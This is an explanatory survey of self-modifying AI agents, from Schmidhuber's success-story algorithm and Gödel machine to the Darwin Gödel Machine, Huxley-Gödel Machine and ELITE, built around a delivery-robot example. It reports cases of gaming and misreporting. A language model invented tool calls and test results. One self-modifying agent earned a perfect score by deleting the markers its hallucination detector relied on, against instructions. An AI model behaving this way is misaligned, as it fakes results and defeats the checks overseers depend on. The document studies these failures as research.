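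Even a complete description may leave out why a setting works. In a separate review of the field, Maes points out that much of a representation's significance depends on circumstances that the representation does not state. For example, a ten-second limit may suit a city whose bridges are usually open, but the number ten does not record that condition. Smith reserved the word "reflective" for systems that can reason about themselves beyond the here and now, and Maes wrote that nobody had yet built one. A robot with full access to its own code would still need evidence from its deliveries to evaluate its new search, and a criterion for judging that evidence.

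## Can an agent judge changes to itself by the reward that follows?

The most direct evidence about a change is what happens after it. If the delivery robot counts each delivery as a reward, it can keep a change when deliveries come faster afterwards and reverse it when they don't. Jürgen Schmidhuber outlined such a method, later known as the **success-story algorithm**, in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994). *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes how it works and tests it.

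### One life and one clock

The algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Schmidhuber and colleagues give the agent a single life, from time 0 to time T, with a clock that never resets, whereas many reinforcement learning programs practise in separate trials and restart the clock for each one. Everything the agent does takes some of that time, including calculating, learning and trying out what it has learned.

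Learning is therefore one more action, like driving down a street. It differs from other actions only in that it can change the policy, which is typically a set of probabilities for what to do next. The same policy determines how the robot drives, when and how it learns, and how it changes its way of learning. The designers don't build separate levels for these.

The agent tries to earn reward faster in the rest of its life than it has so far, so it has to decide how much of its past to compare against. The last ten minutes may have been unusually lucky, and its whole life includes methods it gave up long ago. The success-story algorithm measures the reward rate since each change the agent has made and not undone.

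### The algorithm and the chain it enforces

Before the agent changes part of its policy, it saves the old version of that part on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first. The stack also holds checkpoints, each recording a time and the total reward up to then. R(t) stands for the total reward up to time t. When the agent evaluates itself at time t, it does the following:

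1. It looks up the newest checkpoint, t′, and the one before it, t″. If there is only one, t″ is 0. If there are none, it adds a checkpoint for the present and carries on.
2. It tests whether it has earned more per unit of time since t′ than since t″:

   [R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′) > [R(t) − R(t″)] / (t − t″).

3. If so, it keeps the changes it made after t′, adds a checkpoint for the present and carries on.
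4. If not, it restores the parts of the policy that it saved after t′, deletes that checkpoint and returns to step 1.

An agent can make several changes between two checkpoints, and it then keeps or undoes them together. If t₁, t₂, …, tₖ are the surviving checkpoints from oldest to newest, every evaluation ends with

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)] / (t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)] / (t − tₖ).

The first term is the average over the agent's whole life. Each later term is the average since a more recent checkpoint, and each is higher than the one before. The name "success story" refers to this rising series. An agent that never changes itself satisfies the condition too, because it has no changes to judge.

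### The robot's first 300 minutes

Suppose the delivery robot completes 10 deliveries in its first 100 minutes and then makes change A. It completes 20 deliveries in the next 100 minutes, so A passes its first evaluation. The robot then makes change B and completes 15 deliveries in the next 100 minutes. At minute 300, its record is as follows.

| Measured from | Deliveries | Minutes | Deliveries per minute |
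|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 45 | 300 | 0.15 |
| Change A | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Change B | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |

The robot undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. It then keeps A because the rate since A, 0.175, is higher than its lifetime rate, 0.15.

The slump after B also lowered the rate since A, which had been 0.20 at minute 200. Schmidhuber and colleagues intend this, because an early change can lead to later ones. If A altered how the robot looks for improvements, then B is partly a result of A. If the robot had made no deliveries after B, the rate since A and the lifetime rate would both have been 0.10, and the robot would have undone A as well.

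The 100 minutes under B stay in the record after the robot undoes B, and this can lead it to keep a bad change. Suppose that the robot would return to 0.20 deliveries per minute with A alone, but at minute 300 it makes a change C that holds it to 0.18. At minute 400, the rate since C is 0.18 and the rate since A is about 0.177, so the robot keeps C. The test in effect compares the rate since C with the rate between A and C, and B lowered the rate for half of that earlier period. As long as the rate stays at 0.18, the robot will keep C even though C makes it slower.

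### The same test for every level

The success-story algorithm stops the regress of checking by using one test for all levels instead of a separate judge for each. It puts a new way of driving, a new way of learning to drive and a new way of choosing among learning methods on the same stack and applies the same comparison to each. A new learning method passes if the changes it produces bring in more reward, so the agent doesn't need a theory of what makes a learning method good.

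The time an agent spends on reflection also counts in its reward rate. If the robot spends twenty minutes on a statistical analysis of its past changes, it makes no deliveries in that time and its rate falls. If its policy leads it to do this too often, the change that gave it the habit may fail the next evaluation. Horvitz and Breese needed a formula to set aside time for metareasoning, but here the measured rate already includes that time. However, the robot only learns that an analysis was too long after it has spent the time.

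The policy can also control when the agent evaluates its changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues see no good way to fix this timing in advance, because nobody knows how long a change takes to affect reward. An agent that evaluates too early discards useful changes and earns less reward, so it may then undo the changes that led it to evaluate too early.

The comparison, the clock and the definition of reward stay fixed. The designers have to make sure these are right, because a robot whose reward ignores late parcels can build up a long success story while more and more parcels arrive late.

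### A maze with moving goals

The first set of experiments combined the algorithm with Levin search, which finds programs by trial. Levin search builds programs from a few basic instructions and gives each program running time in proportion to its probability. If it finds no solution, it doubles the time and tries again. Likely programs are therefore tried early, and a program stuck in an endless loop can't use up all the time.

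The agents had to find their way through mazes while sensing only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to the left and right were free. Levin search on its own solved a maze of 39 by 38 squares in about 97 million steps, finding a four-instruction program that took the shortest route of 127 steps. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had similarly limited information and did not solve the maze within a billion steps. This is good evidence for Levin search on problems that short programs can solve, but the result did not involve the success-story algorithm.

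Its own test used a smaller maze, 23 by 23, with seven goals at increasing distances. In the first ten rounds, the agent had to find goals 1 to 4. Schmidhuber and colleagues added another goal every ten rounds, so the last ten rounds included all seven. An adaptive version of the search raised the probabilities of the instructions that had worked whenever it found a goal. This helps if the next goal needs a similar program, but can do harm if it doesn't. The success-story algorithm determined which adjustments to keep.

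| Thousands of steps needed | Adaptive search alone | With the success-story algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 rounds, starting afresh whenever the goals changed | 1,670 | 1,050 |
| All 40 rounds, keeping earlier experience | 1,820 | 873 |
| First round with goals 1–6, keeping earlier experience | 192 | 85 |
| First round with goals 1–7, keeping earlier experience | 289 | 230 |

Keeping earlier experience made the adaptive search slower overall when it worked alone, but faster with the success-story algorithm. For example, after finding goal 5, the search strongly favoured the shortest program that reached it. This made it unlikely to try the program needed for goal 6, which had a different last instruction. With the success-story algorithm, the agent undid some of the adjustments as time passed without new rewards, which made the right instruction likely again. The adaptive search alone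 ended the run with 996 adjustments in place, compared with 63 with the success-story algorithm.

These figures are each method's best results. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates, which set how strongly a success changes the probabilities, and they added a little noise to the success-story version because it helped. A robot with only one life couldn't tune itself this way beforehand. But the success-story version solved all the tasks at every learning rate, while the search alone, when it kept earlier experience, worked only at small ones. For an agent that can't choose the best learning rate in advance, working at all of them may matter more than saving steps.

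*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a later paper by Schmidhuber, describes earlier attempts to adjust Levin search through experience as heuristic and "prone to overfitting", that is, adapting too closely to past problems. This happened with goal 5, and the success-story algorithm could correct it only after the search had lost time.

### Agents that choose their own changes

In the maze test, the agent evaluated the results of a learning method it could not alter. Schmidhuber and colleagues went further with **incremental self-improvement**, a design in which the agent assembles its own learning method from simple instructions.

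One such agent had to learn to compute functions. Its policy consisted of 50 cells, each with its own probabilities for seven instructions. Four instructions did arithmetic or copied numbers, and a fifth returned to the first cell. The sixth raised a probability somewhere in the policy by 15 per cent, and the seventh ended a series of such changes and started the countdown to an evaluation. Because the sixth instruction could raise the probability of any instruction, including itself, the agent could change how often and where it changed itself.

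The first function was x + y. The tasks then moved gradually to x + y − z, followed by its square, fourth power and eighth power. After about 100 million trials, the agent could compute the last function almost perfectly. It had changed itself roughly 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes survived. It changed itself much more often at the beginning than later, when there was little left to learn.

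Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random guessing would need 10¹⁷ trials to find the last function, about a billion times as many. The comparison favours the algorithm because the agent practised on easier functions first, which random guessing would not do. One would expect the rise and fall in self-modification from an agent that learns how to learn, but Schmidhuber and colleagues offer the graph only as a vague idea of what is going on.

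In another experiment, two agents shared a space of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles, two locked doors and two keys. Each could see at most 50 pixels ahead. The first agent had to find its key and open a door for the second. The second then had to go through, find the other key and open the way to the goal. Neither received a reward until one of them touched the goal. That agent then received 5 and the other 3, so each gained from cooperating but gained more by arriving first.

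At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 steps. After 130,000 trials, the average trial was 60 times shorter, at 5,000 steps (Schmidhuber, 2017, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*). Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task. It is a demanding test of whether an agent can judge changes from reward alone, because the reward came so late and so rarely. However, the result averages only four simulations, and the agents ran for a billion steps, which would take the delivery robot more than thirty years at one step per second.

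### When the reward record misleads

The agent's only evidence about each change is the reward per unit of time since it made the change. It can't repeat the same period without the change to compare. Even if deliveries arrive at a steady average rate, a count of 20 in 100 minutes will typically vary by four or five through chance, so the fall from 20 deliveries to 15 might have happened without B.

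The algorithm is better at correcting for good luck than for bad luck. The agent keeps testing the changes that survive, so one that survived by luck may fail later. But once the agent has undone a good change, it gathers no more evidence about that change unless it happens to make it again.

Longer evaluations reduce the influence of luck, and Schmidhuber (2011) claims in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the agent automatically learns to extend them until the figures are reliable. The function experiment gives little support for this, because the agent chose when to end a series of changes but the researchers fixed the wait that followed at five rewards. Waiting is also risky, since an agent that counts rewards to decide when to evaluate will wait indefinitely if a change stops the rewards. Schmidhuber and colleagues reduced this danger by never letting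 the probability of any instruction fall to zero, so the agent always has some chance of doing something different.

Delayed benefits make it even harder to choose when to evaluate a change. Suppose the robot has been making 0.20 deliveries per minute, and a change leads it to survey the city for 100 minutes without delivering anything. Afterwards it makes 0.40 deliveries per minute. Its average since the change does not rise above 0.20 until more than 200 minutes have passed, so if the robot evaluates the change earlier, it will undo a change that would have doubled its delivery rate.

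A changing environment can mislead the agent in either direction. If traffic gets steadily lighter, useless changes survive because deliveries speed up anyway. Suppose instead that a flood begins at minute 200, just after A's first success, and holds the robot to 4 deliveries per 100 minutes. By minute 400, the average since A falls below the lifetime average, so the robot undoes A, even if it would have made only 2 deliveries per 100 minutes without it. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the agent does. But it can work in some competitive settings. In a game where each of three agents chased one opponent and fled from another, all three kept finding changes that passed the test, although their opponents were also improving.

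Undoing a change restores only the agent's policy. The robot can return to its old search limit, but this won't bring back spoiled parcels or customers who have gone elsewhere. If a change leads it to drive into a river, it won't be able to evaluate or undo that change. The algorithm tries every change on the working agent, so it suits settings where an hour of poor performance does little lasting harm. Where the risks are greater, an agent might test changes on a copy of itself first, or require proof that a change will help before making it, as Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine does.

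The algorithm that Schmidhuber and colleagues propose does not guarantee that reward will keep rising from one period to the next or that the agent will ever find the best policy, and they do not predict how fast the agent will improve. They also expect little benefit in simple mazes where the agent can see its position, because efficient methods for those already exist.

### A later comparison

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) tested a version of incremental self-improvement in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The agent could detect only which of the four neighbouring squares were free. When it reached the goal, it received a reward and returned to a starting point, but no signal told it that a new trial had begun. In the difficult mazes, each agent had 80 million steps.

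By the end, the self-modifying agent earned reward at only about 2 per cent of the best possible rate. A deep recurrent Q-network, which uses a neural network with memory to estimate the value of each action, reached about 40 per cent. The paper attributes the self-modifying agent's poor result mainly to perception. The agent would have needed long sequences of elementary instructions to recognise its surroundings, and it seldom produced useful ones, so even a sound test of changes could help it only a little.

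The researchers also let a self-modifying policy decide when to use and train the Q-network. This combination reached 40 to 50 per cent. The network alone tended to get stuck in side corridors, where the combined agent learned to ignore the network's output. Over the whole lifetime, the difference between the combined agent and the network alone was not statistically significant.

Computation took no time on the agent's clock, unlike in 1997, and this favoured the network. The network's runs on the difficult mazes took 40 to 50 days on a supercomputer, while most runs of the self-modifying agents without the network took 20 to 60 hours. The gap between the plain self-modifying agent and the network was therefore much smaller per hour of computing than it was in the scores.

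The number of surviving changes also jumped at the end of each agent's life, because the agent had evaluated its latest changes only a few times and had not yet removed the bad ones. A change may still be on the stack only because it is new, so the length of the stack is a poor measure of how much an agent has improved.

### Networks that change their own weights

Neural networks offer another way to put learning inside the policy. A network's weights determine how strongly its units influence one another, and a separate algorithm written by people normally adjusts them. In 1993, Schmidhuber proposed a **self-referential network** that could read and change its own weights. Each weight had an address, and the network's outputs could select an address and write a new value there.

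Changing one weight at a time is slow, but a network has far fewer signals than weights. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights and only 64 signals with which to set them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, show that any network that controls all its own values has to use some of them more than once. Their design multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 32 produce all 1,024 changes. Leaving out the functions that keep the numbers within bounds, the update is

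new W = W + β(v − v̄) ⊗ k.

W is the table of weights, and ⊗ means multiplying the two lists. For each input, W produces an output, a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate β. The update moves W's response to the key, v̄, towards its response to the query, *v*. Because W also produces the key, the query and the rate, each update changes how W will update itself next time.

Something still has to set the starting weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that if an outside algorithm sets them, a network with fixed weights and enough memory can do anything a self-referential one can. They therefore propose a method that needs no outside algorithm, called **fitness monotonic execution**. The method starts with a random network, lets the network run and modify itself for 1,000 steps, and stores the result. It then picks a stored version to run next, choosing those with higher average reward more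 often, and repeats the process.

The success-story algorithm keeps a single line of changes and undoes those that fail. Fitness monotonic execution keeps many versions and gives the poor ones little running time, which makes it more like methods that keep an archive of tested copies. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that a single line may explore more slowly and is harder to spread over many processors.

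They compared their method with hill climbing, which selects versions in the same way but creates them by adding random noise to the weights. The first task was to choose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other nothing. The self-modifying network found the right lever after about 40 rounds of change and selection, and hill climbing did equally well. The second task was to balance a pole on a cart. The self-modifying network improved faster on this task and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Since only the source of the changes differed, the faster improvement suggests that selection had also favoured networks that were better at changing themselves.

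In a third test, the two levers swapped payoffs at random intervals. The network learned to switch levers only if it received its latest reward as an input. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal, and the averages in the first two tasks come from five runs. They also leave open whether their selection rule is a simple outside optimiser. They fixed that rule, the structure of the network and the length of each run, so the network can't postpone its evaluation. A change that lowered reward for 2,000 steps before raising it would rarely run long enough to show its benefit.

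## Can an agent test a changed copy of itself before adopting the change?

A software agent can make a change in a copy of itself and give both versions the same tasks. The original keeps working in the meantime, and a copy that fails in simulation does no damage. Agents with the success-story algorithm instead try changes on themselves.

For example, the delivery robot's designers could replay last month's orders to two copies of its route planner, one that searches for ten seconds and one that searches for forty. Both copies would face the same traffic and closed bridges, so a busy week wouldn't give either one an advantage. How well the result applies to future deliveries would depend on how closely they resemble last month's.

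### A family tree of programs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to improve coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model, which reads, writes and runs code, with a **scaffold**, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agents rewrote only their scaffolds. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof, which Zhang and colleagues replaced with a test.

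The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
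4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, to show whether it can still edit code, and usually 50 more if it can.
5. If the child works, it enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Improving the agent is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

The system chooses parents at random, with probabilities in proportion to

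1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

*a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solved 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12. The system is therefore slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent, but every working agent has some chance of being picked.

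The language models, the o1 step and its instructions, the tasks, the scoring, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents all stayed fixed.

### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. They also ran versions with parts switched off.

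| Percentage of tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change hindered all the later ones. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a system that built only on its best agent would have passed over both.

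The evidence that agents became better at rewriting themselves is weaker. On Polyglot, the gap between 38 and 28 per cent is five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, but Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each reduced version. On SWE-bench, the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or with a fixed modifying agent cost about $10,000 each, so the versions used different amounts of computation over the same number of rounds. Better evidence is that 51 per cent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in each of those reduced versions.

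The changes were ordinary software engineering. They let agents view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task, with a language model picking the best.

Some of these changes also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original scaffold. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8, differences that could easily be due to chance.

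### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to remove a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of its work grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code put a special marker in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitation and one for actually using tools.

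One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and such cases were more frequent when the code was visible.

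Testing a copy did not help here because the measurement was faulty. More tasks would have produced the same perfect score. The archive recorded every change, so the researchers could find the trick by reading the code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A program's own score may not reliably predict how good its descendants become. One change might help the program solve a few more tasks but leave the code so tangled that later changes fail. Another might not raise the score at first but make later improvements easier. The two low-scoring ancestors on SWE-bench are consistent with this, although two cases from one run don't show how often it happens.

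In 2025, Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine around this possibility. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the name to Huxley's notion of a **clade**, an ancestor and all its descendants. The system estimates an agent's promise from the results of its whole clade, so an early change gets credit for later changes, as in the success-story algorithm.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 24 each, while agent B solves 24 and its three children solve 33 each. A scores higher than B individually, but A's clade has solved 102 of 240 tasks (42.5 per cent) and B's has solved 123 (51 per cent). The system would therefore be more likely to build on B.

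According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system uses Thompson sampling rather than taking the clade with the highest average, because a new agent may have had too few tests to show its promise. For each clade, the system works out how plausible every possible success rate is, given the successes and failures so far. It then draws one rate at random for each clade, with more plausible rates more likely to be drawn, and extends the agent with the highest draw. After 240 attempts, B's draws stay within a few points of 51 per cent. A new agent that has solved 5 of 10 tasks will commonly draw anything from 36 to 64 per cent, so it sometimes has the highest draw and is extended.

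Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. Their system can only estimate these values, and for an agent without descendants it bases the estimate on the agent's own score. The language model, the tasks and the sampling rule stay fixed.

### Letting agents rewrite how they propose changes

Both systems rely on agents getting better at improving themselves as they get better at their tasks. This is plausible for coding agents, but getting better at planning delivery routes does not make an agent better at rewriting software. Another limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*, is that its agents can't alter the human-written procedure that turns a parent's failures into instructions for the next change.

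Their extended version keeps the archive but makes this procedure part of the code that an agent can rewrite. For instance, an agent could start keeping a list of failed proposals and check it before making a new one. The aim is for agents to get better at improving themselves on any task a computer can do, not just coding.

A better way of proposing changes doesn't solve any tasks directly, so its benefit shows up only in the scores of later children. The rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stay fixed.

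### The best of twenty useless changes

A test score is only an estimate of an agent's ability, and picking the highest of many estimates favours lucky ones. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, and it makes 20 children whose changes have no effect at all. Each child attempts 60 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

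or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is about 12 points. The system would therefore report an improvement from 50 to 62 per cent, although nothing had improved.

This calculation gives every attempt a 50 per cent chance of success. The effect is smaller if all the children attempt the same mix of easy and hard tasks. If each child has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10 per cent chance for each task in the other half, the standard error falls to 3.9 points, and the best child looks about 7 points better.

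Adopting a useless change can block a real improvement if the system compares later children with the inflated score. A child that truly solves 55 per cent of tasks has only about one chance in eight of beating the recorded 62 per cent. If some of the 20 changes are slightly harmful, the child that scores highest by luck may also be one of those.

Luck cannot explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench. If an agent solved 20 per cent of tasks and 80 changed copies were no better, the best copy would typically score about 13 points higher on a 60-task test by chance. The reported gain was 30 points. But the gain on Polyglot shrank on further testing, from 24 points on the 50 tasks that the system had used for selection to 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the other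 tasks was probably even smaller.

### What better testing costs

Testing each changed copy on more tasks makes its score more precise but costs more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so testing 20 copies costs $7,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, which raises the cost to $28,000. Even then, if none of the changes had any effect, the best of the 20 copies would look 6 points better than the original by chance.

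A cheaper method is to choose the winner on the first 60 tasks and then test only that child on 60 fresh ones, for another $350. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so a useless change scores 50 per cent on average in the second test. But the second score has a standard error of 6.5 points, and reducing that to 3.2 takes 240 fresh tasks, which cost $1,400.

A changed copy's final score has to exclude the first results, which were used to pick it for further testing. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on another 140 tasks but then combined those results with the results from the original 60. If a copy gained 12 percentage points by luck on the first 60 tasks, 3.6 of those points remain in the combined score. Once the system has used the new tasks to choose between agents, it needs others for the next unbiased estimate.

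Repeating the same tasks is useful when new ones are hard to find, because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repetition averages out that variation, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. For example, if the delivery robot's copy replays the same month ten times and that month had no flood, the results don't show whether the copy could handle one.

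An agent can also keep its old version and go back to it if the new one performs worse. Storing the old code takes little space, but detecting worse performance requires more tests. Suppose the agent runs each version on 60 tasks and goes back if the new one scores at least 5 percentage points lower. With true success rates near 50 per cent, it will reverse a change that made no difference about 32 per cent of the time. With 240 tasks per version, that falls to about 15 per cent. Requiring a larger drop would cause fewer false alarms but would leave more harmful changes in place.

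### Improvement without task scores

Because testing is so expensive, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system that uses no task scores. The system, ELITE, inspects the code of changed copies instead. In each round, a language model examines the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the system builds each one in a separate copy of that agent. The model then compares the copies, looks for changes that complement, duplicate or contradict one another, and writes a new agent that combines the compatible changes.

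In one round, for example, one copy reported whether a command had failed but stalled when a command produced a lot of output. Another could read long output but did not report failures. The combined agent did both, whereas a system that had to pick one copy would have lost one of the improvements.

The only tests inside the process automatically check that the program compiles, loads its tools and handles messages in the right order. If the new agent fails them, the old one stays in use. The language model, the stages of each round and these tests remain fixed, and the instructions forbid changing the tests.

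Ren and colleagues compared three systems that had the same starting agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro for selection, and the researchers then scored all three on those tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Percentage of tasks solved | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of a run |
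|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | $8 |

The two older systems improved greatly on the tasks they had used for selection but hardly at all on other tasks. The gap between the two systems' scores was no larger than the variation between runs, so judging agents by their descendants made little difference.

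ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, even though it never used results from the 60 tasks available to the two older systems. Adaptation to those tasks may therefore not fully explain the older systems' gains, and the Pro tasks may leave more room for a better scaffold to help. ELITE's lead on the other benchmarks is more informative, although it amounts to five tasks out of 50 on SWE-bench Verified and about three on Polyglot compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE reached 45.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, behind the older systems' 50.0 and 48.3 per cent, and again scored highest on the other two benchmarks.

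ELITE cannot detect when it gets worse. In one run, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent over five accepted changes, but it fell twice along the way. The researchers discovered the drops only when they tested the stored versions afterwards, so ELITE had no scores that could have prompted it to return to an earlier version. The automatic checks also rejected seven copies in that run, six of which had nothing wrong with them.

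The method avoids evaluation only while the agents are changing. Ren and colleagues still needed thousands of task attempts to find out that it works for coding. If the delivery robot used the method to revise its route planner, the robot would be relying on a result about coding until somebody timed its rounds.

### When a model reviews its own revisions

ELITE depends on a language model's judgement of code that the same model wrote. An earlier method, Self-Refine, published by Madaan and colleagues in 2023, has a model comment on its own answer and then revise it. The test results that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented are an early example of what can go wrong. The model explained what each test had verified and concluded from the invented results that its repair was correct.

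A check with outside feedback, such as whether a program compiles or a parcel arrives on time, gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. When a model checks alone, it only rereads what it wrote and judges it again.

In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks from ELITE and left the model to inspect and combine the copies on its own judgement. The final score, averaged over the three benchmarks, fell from 76.1 to 52.0 per cent. The starting agent had scored 62.7 per cent, so without simple outside checks the process made the agent worse, even though the model could read all the code. Both final scores come from three runs.

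In other versions, ELITE chose one of the seven copies instead of combining them. The results come from single runs.

| Percentage of tasks solved | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a copy | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| The model compares copies in pairs | 85.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 |
| The copy that solves most of 30 Pro tasks wins | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |

The model's choices did fairly well, but perhaps not because of good judgement. In the first successful round of one ELITE run, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3. A random choice would have found a good copy six times out of seven, but Ren and colleagues did not test that. When the model compared copies in pairs, the final agent solved nine fewer Polyglot tasks than the starting agent. Outside feedback from SWE-bench Pro might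 not have revealed this drop either, because the same agent did well on that benchmark.

A model's review can still help find obvious mistakes. One agent that ELITE produced has the model review each finished solution. On one task, the model found three stray database files with 15,710 lines of text and deleted them. The final solution was correct, but nobody had tested the solution before the review, so it may have been correct without the deletion.

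Self-review is weakest when the error that produced a bad change also makes the change look right. Suppose that 70 per cent of an agent's revisions are good, and that a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. About 91 per cent of the approved revisions are then good. Now suppose the reviewer is the same model as the agent, and that three quarters of the bad revisions come from a misunderstanding it still has. It approves all of those and 20 per cent of the other bad ones, or 80 per cent of all bad revisions. If it still approves 90 per cent of the good ones, only 72 per cent of the approved revisions are good, compared with 70 per cent without any review.

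Asking the model to review a revision again doesn't help if the model shares the misunderstanding behind the revision. If a revision has to pass three separate reviews and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, more than 99 per cent of the approved revisions are good. With the shared misunderstanding, 69 per cent are good, a slightly lower share than with no review, because the extra reviews reject more good revisions while those based on the misunderstanding pass every time.

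A test breaks this pattern only if it doesn't contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the delivery robot's model misreads a timetable as showing that a bridge is open to traffic at noon. If it writes both a new route planner and a simulated city from that misreading, the planner can pass every test in the simulation and still send the robot to a raised bridge.

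## Can an agent prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A test covers only the cases that somebody runs, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. Suppose the delivery robot considers a new routine for sorting the streets on its map by distance. If the robot can prove that the new routine always returns the same list as the old one in fewer steps, it doesn't need to replay any orders, and chance can't affect the result.

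In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical sentences that refer to themselves. The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proofs with tests.

### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine has a single life, which ends at time T. Its program, *p*, starts with two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary problem solver, such as the robot's existing route planner. The other searches for proofs. The usual goal is to maximise the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

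u = E[sum of rewards from now until T].

The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the program. These cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- rewards, including which inputs count as rewards and what each instruction and outward action costs;
- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds;
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
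- the machine's initial state, including the full code of *p*;
- the utility *u* that the machine should maximise.

Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a complete description of itself, since it can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. They can alter a proof only through a few fixed instructions, for example by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so they can't insert an invalid step. They can also store a candidate rewrite of *p*. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a **target theorem**:

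u(run the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not run it at time t₁).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the result and preparing the switch take time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of *p*, including the proof searcher.
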